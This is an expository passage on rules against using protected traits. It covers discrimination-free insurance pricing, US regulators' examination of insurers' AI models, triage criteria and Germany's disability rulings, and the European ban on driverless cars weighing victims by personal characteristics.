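The blind price for a sports car is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180, and for a family car it is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The car has no effect on anyone's costs, yet a woman with a sports car pays 60 more than a woman with a family car because most sports car drivers are men. If the insurer covers equal numbers of each car, men pay 168 on average and women 132, a gap of 36, or 36% of the original 100. If the insurer instead gives men's and women's costs equal weight, everyone pays 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

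To arrive at 150, the insurer had to know what men and women cost separately. Without records of sex, it would have seen only that sports cars cost 180 on average and family cars 120. It would have seen the same averages if those were the true costs regardless of the driver's sex, and then they would be the right prices. The insurer cannot distinguish these two situations without *D* in its records. It therefore needs to know the sex of past customers, although it can price a new applicant's policy without asking for the applicant's sex.

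Yang and Dobbie's first bail model uses the same idea, training with race and then scoring everyone at the average. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor had proposed it in 2011, and Aseervatham and colleagues used their version as a benchmark for German car insurance. Aseervatham and colleagues estimated the insurer's 2011 prices with sex dropped from the model and compared them with the benchmark prices, which are free of proxy effects. The two sets of prices were almost identical for middle-aged drivers but differed for the young and the old, most of all for young women. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and women's 59, so engine power could partly stand in for sex in a model that left it out.

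Insurers can usually find out a customer's sex, but they rarely record ethnicity, which European data protection law makes hard to collect. The omission could matter because, in a test on a motor insurer's customers, standard models would have charged young members of one ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices. Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* describes the test, which the four inventors of the discrimination-free price carried out.

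Statisticians have developed two methods that reduce how much the insurer must know about *D*, though both still need some information about it. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) presents a neural network that can learn from data in which only some customers have disclosed the trait. The 2025 paper on privatized attributes uses records with noise deliberately added to hide any one customer's true answer.

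### Objections to the discrimination-free price

The discrimination-free price is less accurate than the blind price. In the car example, it differs from a driver's expected cost by 50 on average, compared with 32 for the blind price. An insurer that adopted the method alone would lose money, because a rival using blind prices would offer family-car drivers 120 instead of 150, and the first insurer would keep the sports-car drivers, who pay 150 and cost 180. A regulator who wants discrimination-free prices would have to impose them on every insurer.

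Even then, insurers would earn 30 on each family-car driver and lose 30 on each sports-car driver, so they would have a reason to pursue family-car drivers and discourage sports-car drivers. *The goal of risk equalization in regulated competitive health insurance markets* describes how health insurers do this when they are not allowed to vary their premiums, for instance by advertising selectively or by skimping on services that sicker people want. The usual remedy is to compensate insurers for the risks they take on. Here, insurers would pay 30 into a common fund for each family car and draw 30 from it for each sports car.

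Customers might also leave the market. This is a minor worry where insurance is compulsory, as liability cover is for German cars. Where people have a choice, the evidence from the European ban is mixed. Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, studied Germans who could choose between public health insurance, which never priced by sex, and private insurance, which had charged women more. Before the ban, men were about 0.6 percentage points a year more likely than women to switch to private insurance. The difference shrank afterwards. Because women have higher medical costs on average, this is the kind of selection economists predict, but it also left the public system with a better mix of risks than it would have had without the ban.

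Jaspersen, Richter and Soika (2015), in *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation*, examined 18,764 German annuity contracts that offered two kinds of guarantee. Because women live longer, the ban on pricing by sex made one kind cheaper for women and more expensive for men, and did the reverse for the other. In theory, each sex should have chosen more of the guarantee that became cheaper for them and less of the other. But both sexes chose less of both, compared with buyers of a state-subsidized annuity that had been unisex since 2006. The researchers suspected that bad publicity about unisex pricing had put people off, but they had no data to test this.

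Economists also object to any ban on pricing by sex or age because different groups would need different prices to end up in the plans that suit them best. Geruso (2017), in *Demand heterogeneity in insurance markets*, found that men and women with the same expected medical costs wanted very different amounts of health insurance, as did younger and older people.

Whether the insurer stays solvent depends on the weights. If 70% of its customers are men, claims average 170 per customer, but equal weights bring in only 150. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* treats the customers' actual mix as the natural choice of weights. Here, weights of 70% and 30% would cover the claims because men cost 100 more than women to insure in both cars.

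Suppose instead that sex matters only in sports cars, where men cost 300 and women 100, and that everyone in a family car costs 100. The insurer again covers equal numbers of each car, and half its customers are men. Weights of one half give prices of 200 and 100, an average of 150, while claims average 180. The insurer could raise every premium by 20%, but then family-car drivers would pay 120 and subsidize sports-car drivers. Giving men a weight of 80% would also cover the claims, but the prices would be 260 and 100, the same as the blind prices. These prices still count as discrimination-free under the formula, since the weights do not depend on the car. A regulator who adopted the method would therefore also have to control the weights.

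It would also have to decide whose mix of men and women counts. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, distinguish an insurer's current customers from the wider population that a regulator may care about. Surcharges and rebates that cancel out across one group may not cancel out across the other. If each insurer uses its own customers' mix, two insurers may charge the same driver different prices only because one has more male customers. Using the same mix for every insurer avoids this, but some insurers would then need to adjust their prices further to cover their claims.

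The method also doesn't guarantee that men and women pay the same on average. If a sports car added 50 to anyone's costs in the first example, the discrimination-free prices would be 200 for sports car drivers and 150 for everyone else. Men would then pay 190 on average and women 160, because more men drive sports cars.

Lindholm and colleagues argue against removing such gaps. In their example, claims depend on two permitted factors, and an insurer that knows both learns nothing more about claims from the forbidden trait. The first factor determines a customer's expected cost, and so her price, while the second affects only how much her claims may vary around that cost. Among one company's customers, the first factor happens to have a weak correlation of 0.1 with the trait. Demographic parity would stop that company from using the factor, while a competitor whose customers showed no such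 correlation could still use it. The price also fails the other two group tests they consider. One compares prices among people with equal claims, and the other compares claims among people with equal prices. The price fails the last test because it does not reflect the second factor, which is closely correlated with the trait. This is a strong case against imposing equal averages company by company. A legislature might still want to narrow the gap between men and women across the whole market, and could do so openly with a subsidy.

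A woman who pays 150 and costs 100 has the opposite complaint. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) advocates a weak version of the test that compares claims among people who pay the same price. In the car example, any price that ignores sex fails even a comparison of average claims, since men cost twice as much as women in either car. Requiring men and women who pay the same price to have equal average claims is the old idea of actuarial fairness applied to each sex, and European law rules it out.

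### How American regulators examine insurers' models

No American state requires discrimination-free prices in this sense. Colorado's broader 2021 statute, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources*, covers data from outside the traditional insurance file, such as shopping habits, and the models that use them. Under the statute, an insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of such a model is correlated with race, sex, disability or another listed trait and leaves the group with that trait worse off by more than the underlying losses and costs can explain.

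This is an outcome rule with an allowance for risk, and it would probably miss the proxy effect in the car example. Under the blind prices, men on average pay 36 more than women and cost the insurer 100 more, so neither sex as a whole has an obvious grievance, even though the woman in the sports car still pays 80 more than she costs.

Colorado's detailed rules began with life insurance in 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extends them to private car insurance and health plans. The extension took effect on October 15, 2025, and the state has been able to demand evidence of compliance from car and health insurers since July 1, 2026, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025). Insurers must write down principles for using external data and models. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves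 Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) advises them to make directors and senior managers accountable for oversight.

The rules also require an annual report that describes the insurer's statistical tests for unfair discrimination. But the division has waived this part of the report until it adopts a testing standard, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Under a 2023 draft testing standard for life insurance, insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses, and investigated further if approval rates differed between racial groups by five percentage points or more.

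In a July 2024 circular letter, New York's Department of Financial Services said it expects insurers to test external data and AI systems before using them to set prices or choose customers. An insurer should check whether the data or system works as a proxy for a protected trait and whether it has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it has such an effect, the insurer needs a legitimate explanation and should look for a less discriminatory alternative, much as under the disparate impact test in employment law. The department expects tests only for traits that the insurer has on file or can reasonably infer by accepted statistical methods. It does not prescribe a single measure or a maximum gap between groups.

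The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model rules for the states, is developing a set of questionnaires for examining insurers, called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues report in *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* that 12 states tried it out from March to September 2026. The first questionnaire covers how much a company uses AI, and examiners can follow up with others on governance, high-risk models and the data behind them. NAIC (2026) working papers describe states using the tool to examine both insurers' finances and their treatment of customers.

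Trade groups heavily criticized the tool before the pilot began, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The association's working group expected to publish a revised draft for comment in September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). Minutes from February mention possible adoption at the fall meeting. In *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, the law firm Foley tells insurers to treat a request as an early examination, because their answers may influence which companies regulators look at more closely.

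## Medical triage: which facts about a patient may count

When a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it, doctors must choose whom to treat, which they call triage. The patient they turn away will probably die, and the hospital cannot spread that loss the way an insurer that may not price by sex can spread the extra cost across its customers. Almost all triage schemes let doctors consider who is likely to survive with treatment, but almost none now let them consider who is more useful to society. Most of the disagreement is about age, disability and the number of years a patient has left.

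### The Seattle committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm. The tube let people with failed kidneys use a dialysis machine every week for years, instead of only in short emergencies. A dialysis center opened in Seattle in 1962 with far fewer places than candidates. Doctors screened the candidates and turned away children and people over 45. A committee of seven anonymous volunteers, including a minister, a banker, a housewife and a labor leader, then chose among the rest.

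The journalist Shana Alexander described the committee's work in *Life* magazine that November. Its members considered each candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential". They had no formula for combining these facts. At one point they discussed whether a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six.

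In 1968 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier accused the committee of judging people by its own middle-class values. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Their complaint was partly that the committee measured social worth badly, which a better committee might fix. In 1970 the theologians Paul Ramsey and James Childress made a more basic objection, that a person's usefulness gave her no greater claim to be kept alive. They thought that once doctors had identified the patients who could benefit, they should choose among them by lottery or order of arrival. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, by contrast, had argued a year earlier that a society investing scarce resources in a patient may consider what it will get back.

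The opponents of using social worth largely won. Under the American Medical Association's current code of ethics, doctors should not allocate scarce treatment by social worth, or by how much patients contributed to their own illness, for instance by smoking. Many pandemic plans give health workers priority, but usually on the grounds that those workers will save other patients.

### From survival to ability to pay

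The American code is more permissive about other facts. It lets doctors consider how likely a treatment is to work, how long its benefit will last and how much it will improve the patient's quality of life. These criteria can favor different patients.

Short-term survival means getting through the present illness. If a hospital ranks patients by this alone, it will save the most lives it can, provided its estimates are right and the patients need similar amounts of care. Long-term life expectancy is how many years a patient can expect to live after that. A patient with advanced cancer may be as likely as anyone else to survive pneumonia but have only two years to live.

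Health economists often combine length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with some disability counts as less, say 0.7. A treatment that adds ten years of life is therefore worth 10 QALYs for a patient in full health and 7 for a patient with that disability. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because someone who already has the misfortune of a disability also gets a weaker claim to treatment. American governments have tended to agree with him. In 1992 federal officials rejected Oregon's plan to ration public health insurance, partly because it relied on survey ratings that they thought undervalued life with a disability. Since 2010 federal law has barred Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

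The rules on ability to pay are more mixed. Congress removed it from most dialysis decisions in 1972 by extending Medicare to most Americans with kidney failure. American emergency departments must also stabilize patients whether or not they can pay. But transplant centers still check whether candidates can afford the surgery and the drugs they will need afterwards, on the grounds that a patient who stops taking the drugs will lose the organ. The centers are then using money to predict medical success, much as insurers use sex to predict claims.

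### How a neutral score can count a disability

Doctors deciding under pressure often rely on a score. The best known is SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which intensive care specialists published in 1996 to describe how sick a patient is. It assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Higher totals go with a higher risk of death. Age and disability are not inputs.

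The brain points come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds scores for eye opening (up to 4), speech (up to 5) and movement on request (up to 6). A full 15 adds nothing to the SOFA score, while 10 to 12 adds 2 points. A woman with cerebral palsy who is fully alert but has never been able to speak gets 4 for her eyes, 1 for speech and 6 for movement, a total of 11. She therefore has 2 SOFA points even when she is well.

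Those points could keep her from getting a ventilator. Under a model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, which many American hospitals drew on in 2020, a SOFA score below 6 puts a patient in the top band and a score of 6 to 8 in the next. If pneumonia gives this woman 5 points, the points for her speech raise her total to 7 and move her down a band. A patient who was just as ill but could speak would stay in the top band. Her silence is scored as a sign that her brain is failing, which it would be in most patients. In her case the score understates her chances, so correcting it would make it more accurate as well as fairer.

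A chronic illness is harder to classify. Someone on long-term dialysis may get the full 4 kidney points, but removing all 4 would overcorrect, because some may reflect a real extra risk of dying from the infection.

The Pittsburgh policy also counted long-term life expectancy directly. Each patient got 1 to 4 points based on their SOFA score, and doctors added 2 more if they expected the patient to die within five years even after successful treatment. Patients with lower totals went first. Someone with a SOFA score of 5 who was expected to live four years would have 3 points. Someone with a SOFA score of 7 and no other illness would have 2, and so would get the ventilator first despite having the worse SOFA score.

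Frailty scales have a similar problem, because they rate people partly by how much help they need with daily life. In March 2020 Britain's health guidance body, NICE, told hospitals to use one when deciding whom to admit to intensive care. Disability groups objected, and within days NICE added that doctors should not use the scale on younger people or people with stable long-term disabilities.

### The complaint against Alabama

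Alabama's 2010 plan for a ventilator shortage listed conditions that could disqualify a patient, including "profound mental retardation" and moderate to severe dementia. On March 24, 2020, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national disability organization, complained to the civil rights office of the federal health department that the plan broke federal laws against disability discrimination. An intellectual disability does not necessarily make a patient less likely to survive a lung infection, so the plan could exclude patients with a good chance of survival.

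The office announced a resolution on April 8. Alabama had already issued newer guidelines, but the 2010 document was still on state websites. The state agreed to take down the links and make clear that the old criteria no longer applied. It also promised not to single out disabilities in this way again and not to use age cut-offs that exclude whole categories of people. The office closed the case without ruling on whether the plan had been illegal.

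Agreements with Tennessee and Utah later that year dealt with less obvious problems. Both states accepted that hospitals may have to adjust severity scores for patients who already have disabilities, such as the woman who cannot speak. Utah also dropped long-term life expectancy as a criterion.

### Germany's list and its collapse

Germany had no triage statute when the pandemic began. Doctors relied on recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine, to prioritize patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness. Nine people filed a constitutional complaint because they feared that hospitals would treat their disabilities as signs of a poor chance of survival. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ruled for eight of them on December 16 in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*. The German constitution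 forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the court held that the legislature had violated this provision by doing nothing to protect disabled people in triage.

The court accepted the chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion because using it does not involve judging what a life is worth. It did not accept long-term survival, because people whose disabilities shortened their lives, or whose doctors wrongly assumed so, would regularly lose out. The court also accepted that other illnesses may count if they reduce the chance of surviving the acute one. But it worried that doctors would confuse disability with such illnesses, and that people who need daily assistance would be rated as frail. DIVI's text did not rule out these mistakes clearly enough.

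The court let the legislature decide whether to prescribe criteria, procedures or both, and Parliament chose both. In December 2022 it added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act, so that only "current and short-term" survival prospects could decide who got intensive care. The section barred doctors from considering disability, age, remaining life expectancy, frailty or quality of life. Two experienced doctors had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section also banned ex-post triage, which means taking a bed from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. The rules covered only shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease, so they would not have applied after an earthquake.

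The wording implied that age does not affect short-term survival, which is medically doubtful. Robert Raschke and colleagues reported in 2021 that age alone predicted deaths among ventilated Covid patients better than SOFA did. In pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, age ranked the two correctly 66% of the time and SOFA 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors following section 5c could still consider a weak heart or damaged lungs, but they had to assess each patient's organs and ignore age.

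Fourteen emergency and intensive care doctors challenged the law. In an order dated September 23, 2025, and published on November 4, the Constitutional Court declared section 5c void. According to the Library of Congress article *Germany*, the court rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions, but found that the section restricted their occupational freedom, which includes choosing how to treat patients. Only a valid law can justify such a restriction, and the federal parliament had no power to pass this one. In the court's view, parliament's power to legislate on fighting infectious diseases did not extend to allocating beds during a shortage they cause. Two of the eight judges dissented.

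The court did not decide whether the list of forbidden facts was right or whether the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable. The 2021 duty to protect disabled people remains, but it now falls mainly to the sixteen federal states (Länder). *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act*, by the law firm Heuking (2025), concludes that until the states act, doctors decide at their own discretion within professional standards.

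Germany's states have moved slowly. In December 2025, Berlin's government said it wanted the same rules in all sixteen states, but it described no draft. It was answering a written question from a Green legislator (Wahlen 2025, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*). The states' health ministers took up the matter in Hanover on June 10 and 11, 2026, four and a half years after the court told the legislature to act "as soon as possible". They agreed, with no votes against, that a statute must protect disabled patients and give doctors legal certainty (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz 2026, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*). But they only commissioned a legal opinion, which is to propose wording and examine whether the states can legislate themselves or need a federal law after all.

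### Should age or life-years count?

Suppose a 25-year-old and an 80-year-old have the same chance of surviving pneumonia, but there is only one bed. Section 5c would have treated them equally. Many people find that hard to accept, and two quite different arguments support their view.

One argument for saving a 25-year-old before an 80-year-old is that the younger patient may gain 55 years and the older one perhaps 8. Saving a life always means prolonging it, so it seems arbitrary to count lives but ignore how long they continue. The other argument, which the health economist Alan Williams called "fair innings", appeals to equality, because the 80-year-old has already had the decades that the 25-year-old stands to lose. Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that favors the young can treat people equally over their whole lives, unlike a rule that favors one race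 or sex. In 2009, Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel built on this idea in a scheme that gives the highest priority to adolescents and young adults and also considers prognosis.

Counting life-years and the fair innings argument give different answers about disability. Imagine a 25-year-old whose condition will probably kill her at 40, and a healthy 55-year-old who can expect another 27 years. Counting life-years favors the 55-year-old. Fair innings favors the 25-year-old, because she has had less of life and will never have much. The usual disability-rights objection is that counting future years penalizes people for having a shorter life ahead. This objection is strong against life-years but does not defeat a rule based on age. Counting life-years accurately would also mean preferring women to men of the same age, which few of its supporters seem to want.

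Fair innings, though, treats people equally over a lifetime only if the same rule applies throughout their lives. Someone who is 80 in a pandemic probably never benefited from priority at 25, because there was no shortage then, so the rule only disadvantages her. It is also hard to justify for an 80-year-old who has had many years but spent most of them ill or in poverty.

Germany's disability organizations want the law to forbid both criteria. Their joint council, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, calls for a ban on using age, life expectancy, any judgment about quality of life, and frailty scales in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026). It also goes further than section 5c on survival. If several patients have a real chance of surviving with intensive care, the council says, doctors must not compare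 their chances, because such comparisons carry a particular risk of discrimination.

This last demand could lead to more deaths. Suppose four patients need two beds and have survival chances of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%. Giving the beds to the first two saves 1.7 people on average, while drawing lots among all four saves 1.1. The council's worry is more convincing when the estimates are 60% and 55%, since a doctor's assumptions about disability could easily account for the difference. A hospital could treat similar estimates as ties and still give a patient with a 90% chance priority over one with a 20% chance.

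Many doctors object to any statutory list. Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement from the city's medical chamber, welcomed the ruling on the grounds of freedom of treatment. The best argument for that position is that legislators cannot foresee the cases, and a fixed rule may force a doctor to let a patient die whom she could have saved. The ban on ex-post triage is the clearest example. If the patient in the last bed has a 10% chance of survival and a new arrival has an 80% chance, the ban lets the first patient keep the bed, so the order of arrival decides. Yet without the ban, patients who recover slowly, including many disabled people, could lose their beds halfway through treatment. Doctors might also face prosecution for homicide if they withdrew a ventilator without legal authority.

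The disability council replies that doctors have no special expertise in preventing discrimination, and that other people's right to life outweighs doctors' occupational freedom. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners add, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), that survival must not depend on where a person lives. The doctors' argument seems stronger against the ban on moving beds than against the list of forbidden facts. A doctor can estimate survival almost as well without considering quality of life, though excluding age would make her estimate less accurate.

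### What the rules would require of software

A hospital that wanted a learned model to follow section 5c's criteria would first have to choose what the model predicts. If developers trained it to predict who would be alive a year later, it would reintroduce long-term survival as a factor, even if it never received anyone's age or life expectancy. They would have to train it to predict survival of the acute illness instead, and decide how many days that covers.

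Training records could also bias a triage model's predictions. If doctors in the past gave up sooner on patients with intellectual disabilities, more of those patients died, and the model would learn that such patients have poor prospects. Its predictions would reflect the effects of those earlier decisions but appear to be medical facts. Hiding the disability from the model would not solve this if the record contained proxies for it, such as a care home address.

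By contrast, a model blind to disability would harm the woman who cannot speak. Given only her coma score of 11, it could not distinguish her from a patient who stopped speaking that morning. To score her correctly, the software needs as input either her disability or something derived from it, such as the change from her usual condition. Using the disability directly breaks the anti-classification formula, since two patients with the same coma score would get different priorities because one is disabled. A sensible rule for triage would therefore forbid using a disability to lower someone's priority but allow using it to correct a measurement. The hospital needs this information about the current patient, whereas the insurer needed sex only in its past records.

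Age would be simpler to exclude, but the model would lose accuracy because age predicts death from Covid so well. It would probably recover some of that accuracy from test results that change with age. This might be legitimate, since Section 5c allowed doctors to consider the state of a patient's organs, but it would be hard to tell how much the model was using the results to assess the organs and how much to infer the patient's age.

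The procedural rules would be demanding too. The disability council wants doctors to record the facts and assumptions behind each decision, including whether they counted other illnesses or frailty. This is easy with SOFA, because anyone can see how many points each organ contributed, but a complex model may give only a probability. The European Union's AI Act classes systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk and requires documentation and human oversight for them. Section 5c provided oversight by requiring two doctors who had each examined the patient to agree. If both had already seen the same software's estimate, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they were right.

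## Driverless cars: the ban on weighing personal characteristics

Developers decide long before an accident how a driverless car will respond when it cannot avoid hitting someone, so legislators can regulate that choice in advance. Germany and the European Union both use an input restriction, which forbids the software to weigh people by their personal characteristics.

### From rule 9 to European law

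The restriction began with an ethics commission that Germany's transport minister appointed in 2016. Its 14 members, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules in June 2017. Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another and bars people who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

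Under rule 9, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reasoned that when developers program a car, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a policy of minimizing injuries may lower everyone's risk equally. The members admitted that they had not fully agreed on this point.

In 2021 the German parliament put part of rule 9 into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. A driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else. If lives are at risk whichever way the vehicle goes, the system may not provide for any "further weighting" by personal characteristics. Parliament left out rule 9's ban on offsetting victims and its sentence about sacrificing people who are not involved.

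The EU adopted the same restriction a year later in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation bars any weighting by personal characteristics "in the event of an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", meaning when the car can spare one person only by endangering another. The car also must not rank the lives of people outside it below the lives of its occupants. Its strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users involved are. This last requirement looks weaker because the other two use "shall".

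Manufacturers have a commercial reason to rank occupants first. In 2016 a Mercedes safety manager, Christoph von Hugo, told a reporter that a car should save its occupants if it could definitely do so. The company soon disowned the remark. That year Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported in *Science* that Americans approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather ride in cars that protected their passengers.

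The EU regulation applies to vehicles that drive themselves within a set area or along a set route, and to cars that park themselves. Under the EU's scheme for small series, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds safety requirements for self-parking cars so that manufacturers can sell them in unlimited numbers, but leaves the ban on weighing personal characteristics unchanged.

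### Who counts as vulnerable

If a driverless car must ignore personal characteristics but should consider vulnerability, may it treat pedestrians, children or wheelchair users as more easily injured than other people?

Pedestrians are the easy case, because being on foot is hardly a personal characteristic. A driver becomes a pedestrian by getting out of her car. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation, whose definitions also apply here, defines vulnerable road users by how they travel, covering pedestrians, cyclists and other people without a motor vehicle, plus riders of powered two-wheelers. A driverless car may assume that a collision would hurt a pedestrian more than it would hurt someone behind an airbag.

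A child on foot is harder to classify, because "the vulnerability of road users" in the requirement would ordinarily include having a small or fragile body, but age is the first example of a personal characteristic in rule 9. The EU regulation also requires driverless cars to obey local traffic rules, and Germany's traffic code requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help. A driverless car in Germany therefore has to recognize these groups or drive everywhere as if they were present.

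One way to reconcile the requirements is to apply them at different times. The ban on weighting appears in the part of the regulation on emergencies, and it applies only once the risk to someone's life is unavoidable. Until then the car may slow down for a child, which does little more than delay other people. If it must then endanger either the child or an adult, any extra protection for the child increases the risk to the adult. This reading is sensible but awkward to program, because the software has to use age up to some moment and then disregard it. A car that swings wide around a child early on may also have fewer ways to avoid an adult later.

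A wheelchair shows how someone moves and that she probably has a disability. The European Commission lists wheelchair users among the road users a car may need to detect. Software that predicted a wheelchair user would jump onto the curb would underestimate the chance of hitting her, so using the wheelchair to predict her movements seems acceptable however rule 9 is read. This resembles correcting a coma score for a patient who could never speak. It is less clear whether the software may also assume that she would be more badly hurt if the car hit her, because that assumption concerns her physical constitution, which rule 9 forbids using.

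### Where age can enter the calculation

Many proposed systems for choosing a car's path compare expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity. For a possible maneuver *a*, let *p*ᵢ(*a*) be the probability that the car hits person *i*, and *s*ᵢ(*a*) the severity of the injury if it does. The expected harm is

*H*(*a*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*a*) · *s*ᵢ(*a*),

and the car chooses the maneuver with the lowest total. Because the formula adds up people, it would usually steer toward one person to avoid two. The EU regulation does not mention numbers of victims.

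Age can enter the formula through *s*, even though nothing in the formula assigns a value to anyone's life. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2013 that a 70-year-old pedestrian hit at 25 miles per hour has about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35. A developer who fits a severity model to accident records will find that including age improves its predictions.

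Suppose a car cannot stop and must steer toward either a 30-year-old or a 75-year-old. The figures below are invented.

| | Left, toward the 30-year-old | Right, toward the 75-year-old | Car steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 50% | 40% | |
| Expected deaths if a collision kills 10% of people at any age | 0.050 | 0.040 | Right |
| Expected deaths if it kills 5% of the young and 15% of the old | 0.025 | 0.060 | Left |
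| Expected years of life lost, with 50 and 10 years remaining | 1.25 | 0.60 | Right |

The first calculation leaves out age, and the car steers toward the 75-year-old. The second uses age only to estimate who would die, and the car steers away from her. The third multiplies those expected deaths by the years each person has left, and the car steers toward her again.

Counting remaining years weighs people by age, so the third calculation breaks the EU rule. The legality of the second depends on what "weighting" means. If it means valuing some lives more than others, the second calculation is legal because every death counts as one. If it means letting a personal characteristic affect the choice, the calculation is illegal because swapping the two people's ages would change the car's direction. The stricter reading fits rule 9 better, because the rule prohibits "any distinction". But it makes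 the car's risk estimates less accurate for the people most likely to die, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement to consider vulnerability.

The best-known planner of this kind, presented in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023) by Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, avoids the problem by leaving age out. It estimates severity from physical facts about the crash, such as speed and mass, and from whether the person has a vehicle's protection. Besides minimizing total harm, it is designed to give priority to whoever faces the worst risk, even out risks between people, factor in who is responsible for the danger and cap the acceptable risk. The three researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. These extra principles do not settle what belongs in *s*, because a severity model that underestimates the danger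 to older pedestrians also makes the planner misjudge who is worst off.

Later work has used the same calculation in learned systems. In 2025 Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train a driving agent with a penalty that combined the probability and severity of a collision. The developers write the penalty, but the training determines how the agent balances it against making progress along the road.

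Age can still affect the car's decisions even if it is left out of the severity model. A model that estimates severity from camera images could infer age from height or posture. Age also affects the collision probability, *p*, since older people tend to cross more slowly and children change direction suddenly. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2025), Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults. If the detector misses a child, the planner in effect sets that child's *p* to zero.

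The new rules for self-parking cars could put some small children at greater risk without anyone weighing their lives against other people's. The rules limit these cars to 30 km/h and require them to avoid hitting anything that crosses their path, so in principle no choice between victims should arise. But the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. If a manufacturer chose the size of a standing five-year-old, a crawling toddler might fall below it.

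Developers also have to decide whether a car may use facts that people control, such as helmet use by cyclists. A car that took helmets into account to reduce injuries would steer toward the more careful rider.

### What people told the Moral Machine

The ban on using age conflicts with what many people say they want. In 2016 researchers, several of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, launched the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill someone. Each session had 13 such scenarios, which varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

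In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analyzed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger people than older ones, so in a direct choice they saved the young about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Participants also tended to spare executives over homeless people, especially in countries with greater economic inequality. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries.

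The visitors chose to take part, and many were young men, so they did not represent their countries. The design also forced them to pick a victim. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to have the car treat both sides equally, and large majorities then wanted it to ignore age, sex and status. The two results are compatible, because someone may lean toward saving the child when she has to choose but prefer a car that ignores age.

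Awad and colleagues pointed out the conflict with rule 9 themselves. They thought officials should know which rules the public might resist and be ready to explain them, but they did not argue that legislators must follow the survey. John Harris, the philosopher who made the double jeopardy objection to quality-adjusted life years, went further in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He argued that popular agreement cannot license a manufacturer to program a car to kill one kind of person instead of another.

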